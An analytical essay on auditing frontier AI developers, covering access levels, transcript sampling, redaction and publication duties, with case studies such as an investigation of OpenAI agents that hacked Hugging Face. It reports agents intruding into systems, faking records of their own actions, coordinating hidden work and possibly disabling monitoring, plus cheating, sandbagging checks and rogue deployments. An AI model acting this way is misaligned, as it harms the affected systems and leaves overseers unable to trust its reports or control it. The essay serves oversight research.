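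Reasoning traces are the working that a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's traces helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Written answers are easier to provide than the access they replace, but they depend on the developer's honesty. A company takes a bigger risk by lying in writing than by saying nothing, so the answers are still useful as long as the auditor's report separates them from what the auditor saw for itself.

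Besides the weights, an auditor may see the model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which two teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The team with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only query the model through an API, the interface that other programs use, did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the exercise can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

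An auditor with access to the model's weights and every training record would still have to interview staff to learn whether a manager had overruled people who wanted to delay a release.

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control unless they get deeper access. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its warning is still plausible because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

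A developer that sees the auditor's test questions can train its next model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The staff expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

### How much access is enough

Goyal and colleagues measured how much audits improve with deeper access, more data and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called "probes", to stand in for human auditors. Each probe receives whatever the auditor could see and outputs a verdict. For each of three tasks, they varied the number of the model's internal layers that the probe could see, the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran each combination 64 times.

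The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for the probes to audit. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them has little need to examine the model's internals.

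In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. Probes were judged on the chance that they rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers added roughly another 0.11.

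The third task, scored on the same measure, was to detect lies by four open language models. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. They reached 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, and further layers barely raised the score.

These probes were trained on the same kind of lie they were tested on. When they were tested on other kinds, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. The lower figure is more relevant to frontier audits, because nobody has a large collection of labelled examples of the deceptions that auditors worry about most.

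The exact figures may not carry over to frontier systems. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs, better probes might do more with the same access, and the experiments didn't cover training records or interviews. But the experiments are good evidence that the value of access depends heavily on the question the auditor is trying to answer.

Goyal and colleagues say auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another, such as more queries for less access. Charnock and colleagues say different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutes, and give backdoors as an example. Both can be right, because more queries can make up for shallow access if the outputs contain the answer, as they did in the fairness task. In the manipulation task, the yes-or-no answers contained no useful signal, so a thousand more of them didn't help.

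Charnock and colleagues didn't run an experiment. They surveyed published evaluations, standards and research, consulted experts, and sorted what they found into three access levels:

- AL1 allows queries and gives the evaluator minimal information. It might suit a minor update to an existing model.
- AL2 adds a partial view of the internals and substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests. It might suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
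- AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. It might suit a much more capable model, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues believe the access levels match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

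Brundage and colleagues start from how confident readers need to be, and work back to the access this requires. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API queries, reasoning traces, filters off, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
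| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals, samples of training and test logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas nobody sampled; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
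| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

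The levels are a considered proposal, but nobody has measured what share of serious defects an audit at each level would catch. The column on what an audit can miss may be the most useful part. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Audits feasible today are therefore better at catching mistakes and negligence than deception, and a developer shouldn't present one as proof of its honesty.

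### Who picks the transcripts

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work and claims that the agents almost never try to disable their monitoring. An auditor draws 300 transcripts at random and finds no attempts. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a random sample contains no attempts, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of transcripts drawn, so a sample of 3,000 would lower it to about 0.1%.

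If the developer picks the 300 transcripts, this calculation no longer works, because it could have left out every transcript that shows the behaviour. All the auditor knows is that at least 300 of the 100,000 are clean, so the rate could be as high as 99.7%. To be sure that the rate is no higher than 1%, the auditor would need to see 99,000 clean transcripts, 330 times as many as in the random draw. (The auditor would then have certainty instead of 95% confidence, but few auditors would think that worth reading another 98,700 transcripts.)

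Who chooses the transcripts therefore matters as much as how many the auditor sees. The right to choose should also be easier to negotiate than a larger number, since 300 random transcripts expose roughly as many of the developer's secrets as 300 that the developer picks. The auditor needs a complete list of transcripts to draw from, but the list needs to show only ID numbers.

A developer may still want to withhold some of the transcripts the auditor draws, perhaps because they contain a customer's data. The cautious approach is to count each withheld transcript as if it showed the behaviour. If the developer withholds six of the 300 and the other 294 are clean, the 95% upper limit on the behaviour's rate rises from about 1% to about 4%, so the auditor can support only a weaker claim. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as existing auditing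 standards allow, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

The limit also depends on some assumptions:

- The auditor recognises the behaviour when it appears. If it notices only half the cases, 300 apparently clean transcripts put the limit at 2%.
- The transcripts are independent of each other. If agents copy each other, 300 transcripts from one group tell the auditor much less than 300 from unrelated tasks.
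- The sample comes from the situations the claim is about. Transcripts from June can't rule out a behaviour that a new model began in July.

Even a low rate of incidents may not be reassuring. If agents complete a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 incidents a day. For behaviour that could be catastrophic the first time it happens, the auditor should search every transcript, probably with software, and use random samples to check how much the search misses.

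### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face illustrates how selection affects an audit. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how they got the evidence.

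The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they could look only at 7 to 13 July.

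The investigators and OpenAI planned two days on site. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided another 200 or so transcripts and the full set of about 1.2 million entries. The entries arrived late on the last day. The first draft of the report warned that the investigators couldn't draw confident conclusions.

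On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying that the data would take much longer to assemble, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They already had the message board, so they picked messages from it at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They could identify which agent wrote only three of the fifteen sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

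OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. This is a sensible way to find some of the agents responsible but can't establish how many there were. The selection could therefore have misled the investigators even if OpenAI wasn't trying to hide anything.

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board and found 1,196 transcripts. The investigators repeated their test and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They had used a random sample to check what OpenAI gave them, though these transcripts weren't themselves drawn at random. Other auditors could run the same kind of check whenever they have a second record to compare with the first.

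The fuller evidence changed the investigators' findings. They had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, and its successor had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. They also learned that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their own actions, mostly as small and obvious tests. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would have contained neither finding.

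The investigators also needed a lot of computing power to analyse the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised their rate limit on its models tenfold, and they used about $400,000 of free credits. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. An auditor with the same transcripts but an ordinary customer's account might have learned very little from them.

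The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could learn from the transcripts what the agents did, but not how the model would have behaved in a different situation.

Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, which hosts a copy, objected to the missing model and the narrow scope. One thought that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and refuse the investigators access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their access was insufficient.

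The critics are right that the report can't show how dangerous OpenAI's agents are in general. Wijk and colleagues didn't claim that it could, and they ended up with fairly good evidence on most of the seven questions. The objection about future access is harder to answer. The team says that worrying about deterring developers affected its judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its substantive conclusions.

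They were right to admit this, but readers can't tell which passages it affected or by how much. They also needed OpenAI's permission for each return visit. An auditor can reduce this pressure by agreeing with the developer, before the first visit, on how it can request more data and when it may return.

### Access that fits the claim

At a minimum, an auditor may endorse a claim only if it has seen evidence that would probably have looked different if the claim were false, and it must tell readers what access it had. Full access can't be part of this minimum, because auditors can check many claims without it and few developers would volunteer for an audit that required it.

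For example, if the developer won't show the training records, the auditor can't endorse a claim that training never rewarded deception. It has to drop that claim or make a weaker one, such as that it found no deception in three weeks of testing through the API. AEF-1 already comes close to this principle. In a passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They fairly criticize it for not specifying which methods an evaluator needs in which situation.

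Both parts of the duty pass the removal test. If an auditor's evidence would look the same whether a claim was true or false, as with the probes limited to yes-or-no answers, readers learn nothing about the claim from its endorsement. If the auditor has good access but doesn't describe it, readers can't estimate how likely the auditor was to find a problem. They may assume that a clean result from a week of queries also covers how the developer trained the model.

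A useful description of access should cover:

- the version of the model and which safeguards were on
- the records the auditor saw, how many existed, and who selected them
- the time and computing power available
- whom the auditor interviewed, and whether the company chose them or sat in
- what the auditor requested and didn't get
- what it accepted on the developer's word

Wijk and colleagues provide most of this. A developer can usually allow it without revealing trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) announced on the day of the agreement that the investigators would publish the terms and scope of their work.

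A duty to list refused access requests can't stop a developer from offering only claims that need little access to check, but the list shows readers part of what the audit didn't cover. If Apollo asked for training records and OpenAI refused, readers would learn more from that refusal than from another set of test results that showed no problems.

It is also hard for auditors to know in advance how much access they will need to check a claim. The Hugging Face investigators only realised how much they were missing after studying the first transcripts. A good contract would let auditors request more access as they learn more, set a deadline for the developer's answer, and provide a quick way to settle disputes, for which Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation. These terms are desirable but not part of the minimum, since an auditor who can't get more evidence can still publish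 a narrower conclusion and explain why.

The Forum's open letter goes much further than this, asking that embedded evaluators have the same access as senior staff doing comparable risk assessments. There is a good case for that standard. The access a company gives its own risk staff is some indication of what the work requires, and a single rule avoids negotiating over each document separately. The standard also lets evaluators notice problems that nobody thought to put in the contract.

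For a broad claim, the two standards require nearly the same access. An evaluator who has to judge whether a company manages its risks well needs to see records from many teams and talk freely with their staff, so access that fits the claim will be close to a senior employee's. For a narrow claim, equal access would add cost and security risk for little benefit. It could also reduce the number of auditors, because a developer can give company laptops to only a limited number of outsiders. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Having many auditors helps less if they all use the same API, because they will tend to miss the same things.

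Equal access can also be too little. Finding out how OpenAI's internal model would behave in a new situation required running it, and by OpenAI's account its own researchers couldn't do that, so access equal to theirs wouldn't have helped. A developer could even meet the letter's standard by withholding information from its own risk staff. Equality with staff is therefore a good starting point for negotiating an embedded evaluator's access, but the auditor still has to ask whether that access is enough to expose a false claim.

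## What stays confidential and what must be published

An auditor with good access learns a lot that the developer would rather keep private, sometimes for good reasons. But people use "confidential" for at least four kinds of material, and a reason for withholding one kind often doesn't apply to another.

| Material | Whom secrecy protects | What relying parties lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secrets and security details | The developer, and customers whose data an attacker could reach | Usually little |
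| Dangerous technical content and unpublished test questions | The public, and anyone who relies on later tests | The chance to have other researchers repeat the test |
| Evidence for a finding | The developer, and staff who spoke to the auditor | The ability to check the finding |
| The conclusion | The developer's reputation and sales | Most of the point of the audit |

Few developers would volunteer for an audit that exposed their trade secrets, and readers of the audit report rarely need to know them. A hospital deciding whether a system is safe to buy would learn almost nothing from a training method that could be very valuable to a competitor. Publishing details of how the developer protects its models would mostly help people trying to steal them.

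Dangerous technical content, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, should stay secret even if the developer is willing to publish it. Auditors may need to withhold test questions even from the developer, so that it can't train a model to pass.

Most arguments about confidentiality are over evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that the information developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk. For example, records of how quickly a company's models are improving are of interest both to its competitors and to anyone worried about the pace of AI.

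An auditor's conclusion is rarely a secret in the ordinary sense, but publishing it can sometimes cause problems. If an auditor concludes that attackers can switch off a company's monitoring, publishing this before the company fixes the problem makes an attack more likely, so a short delay is reasonable. A conclusion can also help competitors, even without details, by revealing that a method works. This benefit is usually small, and if developers could suppress conclusions because of it, they could suppress almost any important one.

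### What readers can learn from a missing report

Suppose 100 developers each commission an audit, 30 of the audits find a serious problem, and the developers block those 30 reports. Readers see only the 70 clean reports. Each of these may be accurate, in which case the blocked reports don't harm a hospital that buys one of the 70 systems. But anyone who treated the 70 as a random sample of the industry would conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 4% of systems have a serious problem, when the true figure is 30%.

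Readers can correct this mistake if they know that 100 audits took place and who commissioned them. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why hiding bad news then tends to fail. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer can publish its score or hide it but can't fake it. If everyone hides, readers assume the average, 50, so developers with more than 50 do better to publish. Readers then know that the hidden scores are all below 50 and assume 25, so developers with more than 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst have anything to gain from silence. If the verdict is just clean or bad, it takes one step, because everyone with a clean report publishes it and readers take silence as a bad report.

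This result depends on readers knowing that the developer has a score to hide, which they don't if the audit was secret. Suppose there are also 100 unaudited systems, with the same 30% rate of serious problems as the 100 audited ones. Readers who can't tell a blocked report from an audit that never happened see 130 systems without a report, and 60 of these, or 46%, have a serious problem. They would therefore assume a 46% chance of a serious problem even when the developer knows its system has one, instead of the 100% they would assume if they knew about the audit. They would also assume 46% for systems that were never audited, when the actual rate is 30%.

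The argument also assumes that publishing can harm a developer only by damaging its reputation. Suppose readers know about all 100 audits, but each report must be published with all its evidence or not at all. Perhaps 20 of the 70 developers with clean results would withhold their reports rather than expose their training methods. If the 30 with bad results also withheld theirs, 50 reports would be missing, and each of those 30 developers could claim to be protecting its secrets. They would lose that excuse if the auditor could publish its conclusion without the evidence, which is the strongest reason for treating the two separately.

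A developer's veto can also make published reports less reliable. An auditor who knows that the developer will block a harsh verdict may soften it so that the public gets to read something. If this happened in 15 of the 30 bad cases, readers would see 85 clean reports, of which 15, or nearly 18%, would be wrong. A hospital that trusted one of those 15 reports could come to harm.

If developers could veto the publication of unfavorable findings, more of them might well let auditors in, and some might then fix the problems. But a developer that wants private advice can hire a consultant, and it should not then advertise the consultant's approval as the result of an audit.

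### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published a conclusion on a question of great public interest, how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, without most of its evidence. METR fears that extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors.

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, lists what METR could see, including test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's past efficiency gains, the computing power it used for different kinds of training, staff numbers and surveys, and its spending on AI agents. METR also did about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on the subject,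 spent a lot of time helping.

METR's main estimate was that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, very roughly 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

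Anthropic had no say over these general conclusions about risk, but it could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version.

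METR put this in a statement at the top of the report. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch) reproduces the statement in German. The report also has a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, but METR says that the table and its other explanations cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

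According to the statement, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Because outsiders can't examine the evidence and decide for themselves, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal on questions this important. That reliance is especially uncomfortable because one of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic.

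METR did publish some of its evidence. Using Anthropic's own index of test results, it estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae explains that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR called three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic supplied these codenames in place of its internal ones. Because the codenames disguised the models' identities, METR could publish the dates when their training finished, which a cruder redaction would have hidden.

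The public evidence isn't a fair sample of what METR saw. Readers learn that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. They don't see most of the evidence METR found persuasive, so anyone who judges METR's case by what is public may underestimate its strength. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at this.

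The redactions also affected the conclusion a little. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. An exact growth rate is both part of the conclusion and a fact about the company's business. A contract that protects "conclusions" should therefore specify how precise they may be. Otherwise, the developer can leave the auditor with a conclusion too vague to use.

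#### Anthropic's reasons

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

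The roadmap argument has some merit. If faster AI development is dangerous, then instructions for speeding it up are a kind of dangerous technical content, and readers of METR's report have reason to want them kept secret. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the company would want to hide the same facts for profit.

One way to separate the two reasons is to ask who else could safely see the evidence. A roadmap is dangerous mainly if a frontier AI developer gets it, so that danger is a weak reason to withhold METR's full report from a government testing institute or another non-profit with good security. If Anthropic refused to show it to them as well, it would have to explain why it expected a leak or admit that its reason was mainly commercial.

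Even without the evidence, the report seems to have changed people's minds. Mowshowitz says it led many people to expect faster progress, though his own views changed only slightly because he had already expected something similar. This is anecdotal, and people can be persuaded by a report that doesn't deserve it. But their reaction was reasonable if they thought METR was competent and had no reason to think it wanted to exaggerate.

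### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It assessed whether AI agents that four developers used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very robust. METR said redactions mattered much less to this report.

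METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could use in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluations for approval. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

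Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could silently leave METR's project for any reason. A company that disliked its private report could therefore stay out of the public one. Readers know which four companies stayed, but can't tell whether any others started and left. METR deserves credit for disclosing this option, which warns readers that the four may not be everyone. It could have done more by publishing the number of companies that started, so that readers would know whether any had left without learning which.

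The report also gives an unusually candid account of milder pressures. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it had a fairly high bar for objecting to them. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that wasn't solidly defensible or particularly relevant. Cutting such claims is normally good editing, but it is worrying here because METR said its need for good relationships with the companies influenced such decisions, and flattering claims presumably didn't face the same test.

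### The talks over editorial control

In September 2026, Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what these evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors.

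Evaluators wanted control of their own findings, as the Forum had demanded in its open letter. On 14 October METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA.

Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide their methods, their conclusions and what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

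Anthropic's caution about new evaluators makes some sense, because an inexperienced group is more likely to misunderstand what it sees or reveal a secret by accident. But redaction already deals with accidental leaks, and the developer can publish a reply to a mistaken report. Requiring the developer's approval also lets it block a correct report. New evaluators therefore get less protection than METR, although they are less able to resist pressure because they lack its independent funding and established reputation.

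Two other measures under discussion would address leaks more directly: having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both are better than editorial control because neither would give the developer control over the auditor's conclusions. However, few employees will criticise their managers in front of a colleague. If the ban on working for two companies applied to whole organisations, it would make an auditor more dependent on a single developer. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. This would be much less of a problem if the ban applied only to individuals.

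Some developers already use contracts that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent, and Reuters has seen one. Whether such a clause amounts to a veto depends on how the contract defines "confidential information". If the term covers everything the auditor learns from the developer, it also covers nearly every conclusion, because the auditor drew those conclusions from that information. The company could then block an unfavorable report without having asked for editorial control. The safest remedy is for the contract to state that the auditor's conclusions are not the developer's confidential information.

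#### What the companies agreed to

By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible in the talks. A week later, it announced terms for METR that were the closest to what evaluators wanted. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories that can be redacted.

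The table compares these terms with those of METR's two reports.

| | *Frontier Risk Report* (May) | Acceleration assessment (November) | Embedded work at Anthropic (terms of October) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could the developer keep the conclusion from readers? | It could leave silently before approving the use of its information | No | No |
| What could it redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information | Narrow categories |
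| What could METR say about redactions? | It noted those it thought highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether the findings depended on them | What kind they are, and whether it thinks them justified |

The acceleration assessment came out three weeks after the October announcement, but it began earlier, and McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme. If the three categories that UA.News names are the only ones, the new terms would have made a big difference to the assessment, because staff numbers and efficiency trends are neither customer data nor legal advice, and most of them reveal little about a model's architecture. METR's first full report under the October terms should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

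OpenAI's November agreements are harder to compare because each assessor has its own. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disclosure periods and resolving disputes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, sets out what Transluce plans to assess and expects to publish, and the conditions its staff will work under.

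Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation is reasonable, since a review of test quality needs less secret material than a review of training. But readers have to study four sets of terms to tell what a gap in one of the reports means. If each assessor publishes its terms in advance, as Transluce did, readers can at least study them before they know the results.

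### Between secrecy and full publication

When a developer won't let the public see the evidence, an auditor still has several ways to make its conclusion easier to trust.

The simplest disclosure is a list of what the developer removed. After METR evaluated GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato explained in a forum comment that the redactions covered details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of them affected METR's conclusions. His explanation took a few lines and revealed no secrets. A list would be more useful if it also showed which conclusion each removed item bears on and whether the item makes the developer look better or worse. Readers of the November report would then not have to guess whether METR was hinting at a stronger case.

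#### Time limits

A time limit can apply to the developer's redaction requests or to the redactions themselves. The Forum asks in its letter for a limit on requests, because a developer with unlimited time to review a draft can in practice block publication. A report on whether a model is safe to release is of little use a year after the release. If the deadline passes without a request, the auditor should be free to publish.

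A redaction can also expire. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and a similar delay would suit many weaknesses in a developer's monitoring. Commercial secrets stay sensitive for longer, but the field moves so fast that Anthropic's training data from October 2026 may be worth little to competitors by 2028. The contract could set an expiry date for each redaction and let the developer extend it by giving a reason, but instructions for making a pathogen should stay redacted permanently.

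Evidence released in 2028 comes too late for someone deciding in 2026. It can still help that person, because an auditor who expects experts to eventually see the evidence has more reason to be careful.

#### A second reader

Another option is to show the full text to a second reviewer, who tells the public whether the redactions are fair and the conclusions follow. METR has done this for Anthropic's risk reports, including the one on Claude Opus 4.6. Because METR had also read the private version of the August report, it could tell that the public version understated the acceleration.

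Nobody appears to have done the same for METR. Suppose an honest auditor misreads ambiguous evidence in 20% of cases. A second reviewer who catches half of these mistakes would reduce the error rate to 10%, but one who shares the auditor's assumptions and catches only a quarter would reduce it to 15%. The best second reader for METR's full report would therefore be someone who doubts that AI is accelerating AI research, rather than another group with the same funders and outlook.

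Each extra reader is another possible source of leaks, though reading the report at the developer's office, on its computers, would reduce the risk.

A second reviewer can also miss evidence that the developer never put in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, states that there were no specific redactions Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR had seen some of the underlying evidence in other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Omitting a table leaves readers as uninformed as redacting it, so a second reviewer should assess both omissions and redactions.

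#### Boards and regulators

The auditor could also give the full report to the developer's board. Directors can order changes and have little reason to leak the company's secrets. But they are part of the developer, so a report that only they read gives outsiders no assurance. Outsiders benefit mainly because directors who have received a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them.

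A regulator is more independent and may have the power to act. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Politicians may not keep the report secret, so a government testing institute would probably be a safer reader. It could publish a short statement on whether it agreed with METR, which would be more useful to the public than knowing that an official had a copy. A government that wants its own AI companies to win may be tempted to keep quiet, so government review would work better alongside an independent reviewer than in place of one.

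### The least an auditor must publish

Of the four kinds of material, only the conclusion has to be public for the audit to pass the removal test. But readers need a few other facts to understand what the conclusion, or its absence, means. When the relying parties include the public, the smallest duty to publish has these parts:

- When the engagement starts, the auditor announces who is being audited, on what questions, and roughly when it will report.
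- It publishes its conclusion on each question in its own words, by a deadline that the developer can't extend indefinitely.
- It says whether the developer removed anything that mattered to a conclusion, and which conclusion that was.
- If it can't publish a conclusion, it says so, and says whether the developer prevented it.

Without the announcement, a developer with a bad report can pass for one that was never audited. The announcement alone may not be enough in practice, because an auditor may be silent when it is late, still arguing about a redaction or out of money. Readers who took that silence as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom described, would wrongly blame an innocent developer. Without the note on redactions, readers would trust a report with most of its evidence missing as much as one they could check.

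The list leaves out evidence because METR's November report was informative without most of it. That depends on METR being fairly independent of Anthropic. An auditor with serious ties to the developer, such as Faculty, would also have to publish enough evidence for others to check its favourable conclusions, or have an independent reviewer confirm them.

METR's November report did well by this standard on its conclusions and on disclosing redactions. The *Frontier Risk Report* fell short because a company could withdraw without the public knowing. SecureBio's review for Anthropic also falls short because Anthropic must approve its publication, although the public knows the review is under way and can ask what happened to it. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom to publish afterwards. It could meet the minimum sooner by letting SecureBio say so if it reaches a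 conclusion that Anthropic will not let it publish.

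## Competence, candour about limits, and care not to cause harm

An auditor that is independent, sees everything it asks for and controls its own report can still tell readers nothing useful if it lacks the skill to find defects. Lack of skill lowers d, the chance of detecting a serious defect, just as lack of access does. But outsiders have more trouble noticing it, because an auditor can't disclose the questions it didn't think to ask the way it can disclose the records it didn't get.

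### What an auditor has to be good at

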